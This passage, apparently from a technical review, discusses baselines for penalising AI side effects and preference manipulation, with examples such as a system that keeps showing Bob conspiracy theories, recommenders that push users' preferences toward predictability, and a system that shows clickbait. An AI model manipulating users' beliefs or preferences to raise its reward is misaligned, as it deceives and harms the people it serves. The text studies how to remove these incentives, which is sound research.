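- the **stepwise inaction** baseline, which is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

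In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty make the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoids both mistakes.

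The stepwise baseline also has problems. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the next baseline already includes the vase on the belt before it breaks, so Krakovna and colleagues also predict what would happen later if the agent did nothing from then on. A harder problem is that doing nothing may be dangerous. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

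Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that undoing an earlier action is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither inaction baseline is good enough.

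A path-specific objective uses a baseline but doesn't penalise the agent for moving the delicate state away from it, so the agent has no reason to take the sushi or put back the vase. It also has no reason to close the door if the vase is part of the delicate state. A dangerous default is still a problem, because a driving agent that assumed its passengers were about to crash would plan for injured passengers.

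The formulas of Farquhar and colleagues, like the stepwise baseline, start from the present state at every step. This can make a change permanent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Each day, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. If he sees them, he believes them the next day, and otherwise he does not. His ratings depend on whether he believes them.

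| | Shown conspiracy theories | Shown nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |
| Bob as a non-believer | −100 | 10 |

Suppose Bob is a believer on the first day. If the designer freezes Bob's state of mind, the system shows him conspiracy theories every day. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If the default is to do nothing, and the designer calculates its effect once from the first day, the system shows him conspiracy theories only on that day, because by the second day he would have stopped believing them.

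If the designer instead restarts the same default every day, the system never stops showing Bob conspiracy theories. On the first day, its best plan is to show them that day and nothing afterwards. But Bob is still a believer on the second day, so the new calculation gives the same plan again.

### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also compared baselines in a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, a neural network chooses articles for a sample of users and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users become more interested in whatever they are shown, and those who click become more likely to return.

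The simulation trains a population of these recommenders, and every 10 steps it replaces the least successful with copies of the most successful. This favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy, using three baselines:

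- the users' starting preferences,
- the preferences users would have after uniformly random recommendations, and
- a rule by which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular at each step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences by the end of training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy or an appreciable change in how fast loyalty shifted. The baseline with random recommendations did marginally better than the others. None added more than 15% to the training time.

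An older method, context swapping, moves recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender benefits from the changes it causes. Krueger and colleagues had found that context swapping did not work well in this simulation. In the newer experiment, it slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

Even random recommendations caused some drift in preferences, because users become more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommendations caused more drift, because they show users the same topics repeatedly. Preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable in the sense the method requires.

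The experiment is good evidence that removing the incentive slows the drift when designers know the equations that govern their users. It is weak evidence about real users, because the simulation assumes that seeing a topic makes people like it more. It also can't show that less drift is better for users, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which changes in preferences would be desirable. The three baselines gave similar results, but none was as unsuitable as the baseline that put the person in the river.

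Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use two similar baselines in a different simulation: users' starting preferences and the preferences they would have after random recommendations. They score the chosen items by each baseline and by users' current preferences, and the penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores.

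| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduces engagement by about 30% but leads to recommendations that users would also have liked without the system's influence. It weakens the incentive to change preferences but doesn't remove it, because engagement under current preferences still counts. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely, but no data on such people exist, so they use random recommendations as an approximation. They also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real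 system.

Outside a simulation whose equations are known, a baseline may also require predictions about people who never appear in the data. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a computer game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent. If the opponent has an expensive mace, the player comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. To freeze the player's opinion of the weapons, the system has to predict the purchases of a player who has learned to use a mace but does not overrate it. If no such player exists, positivity fails. Two models then fit the data perfectly, one predicting purchases from opinions and the other from skills. If the system uses the second model, it still predicts that the player will buy the mace, so it behaves as if the player's opinion had not been frozen.

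Even with perfect predictions, blocking a route leaves its harms out of the calculation as well as its benefits. In another example from the 2024 article by Carroll and colleagues, users like clickbait at first, but seeing it makes them disillusioned with the whole site. An ordinary system that plans far enough ahead mostly shows proper news, because disillusioned users give it less reward. If the calculation holds users' trust at its initial level, or at the level it would have reached with proper news, the system always shows clickbait. If the calculation treated users as already disillusioned, the system would show them news, so the baseline that looks worse leads to better behaviour in this example.
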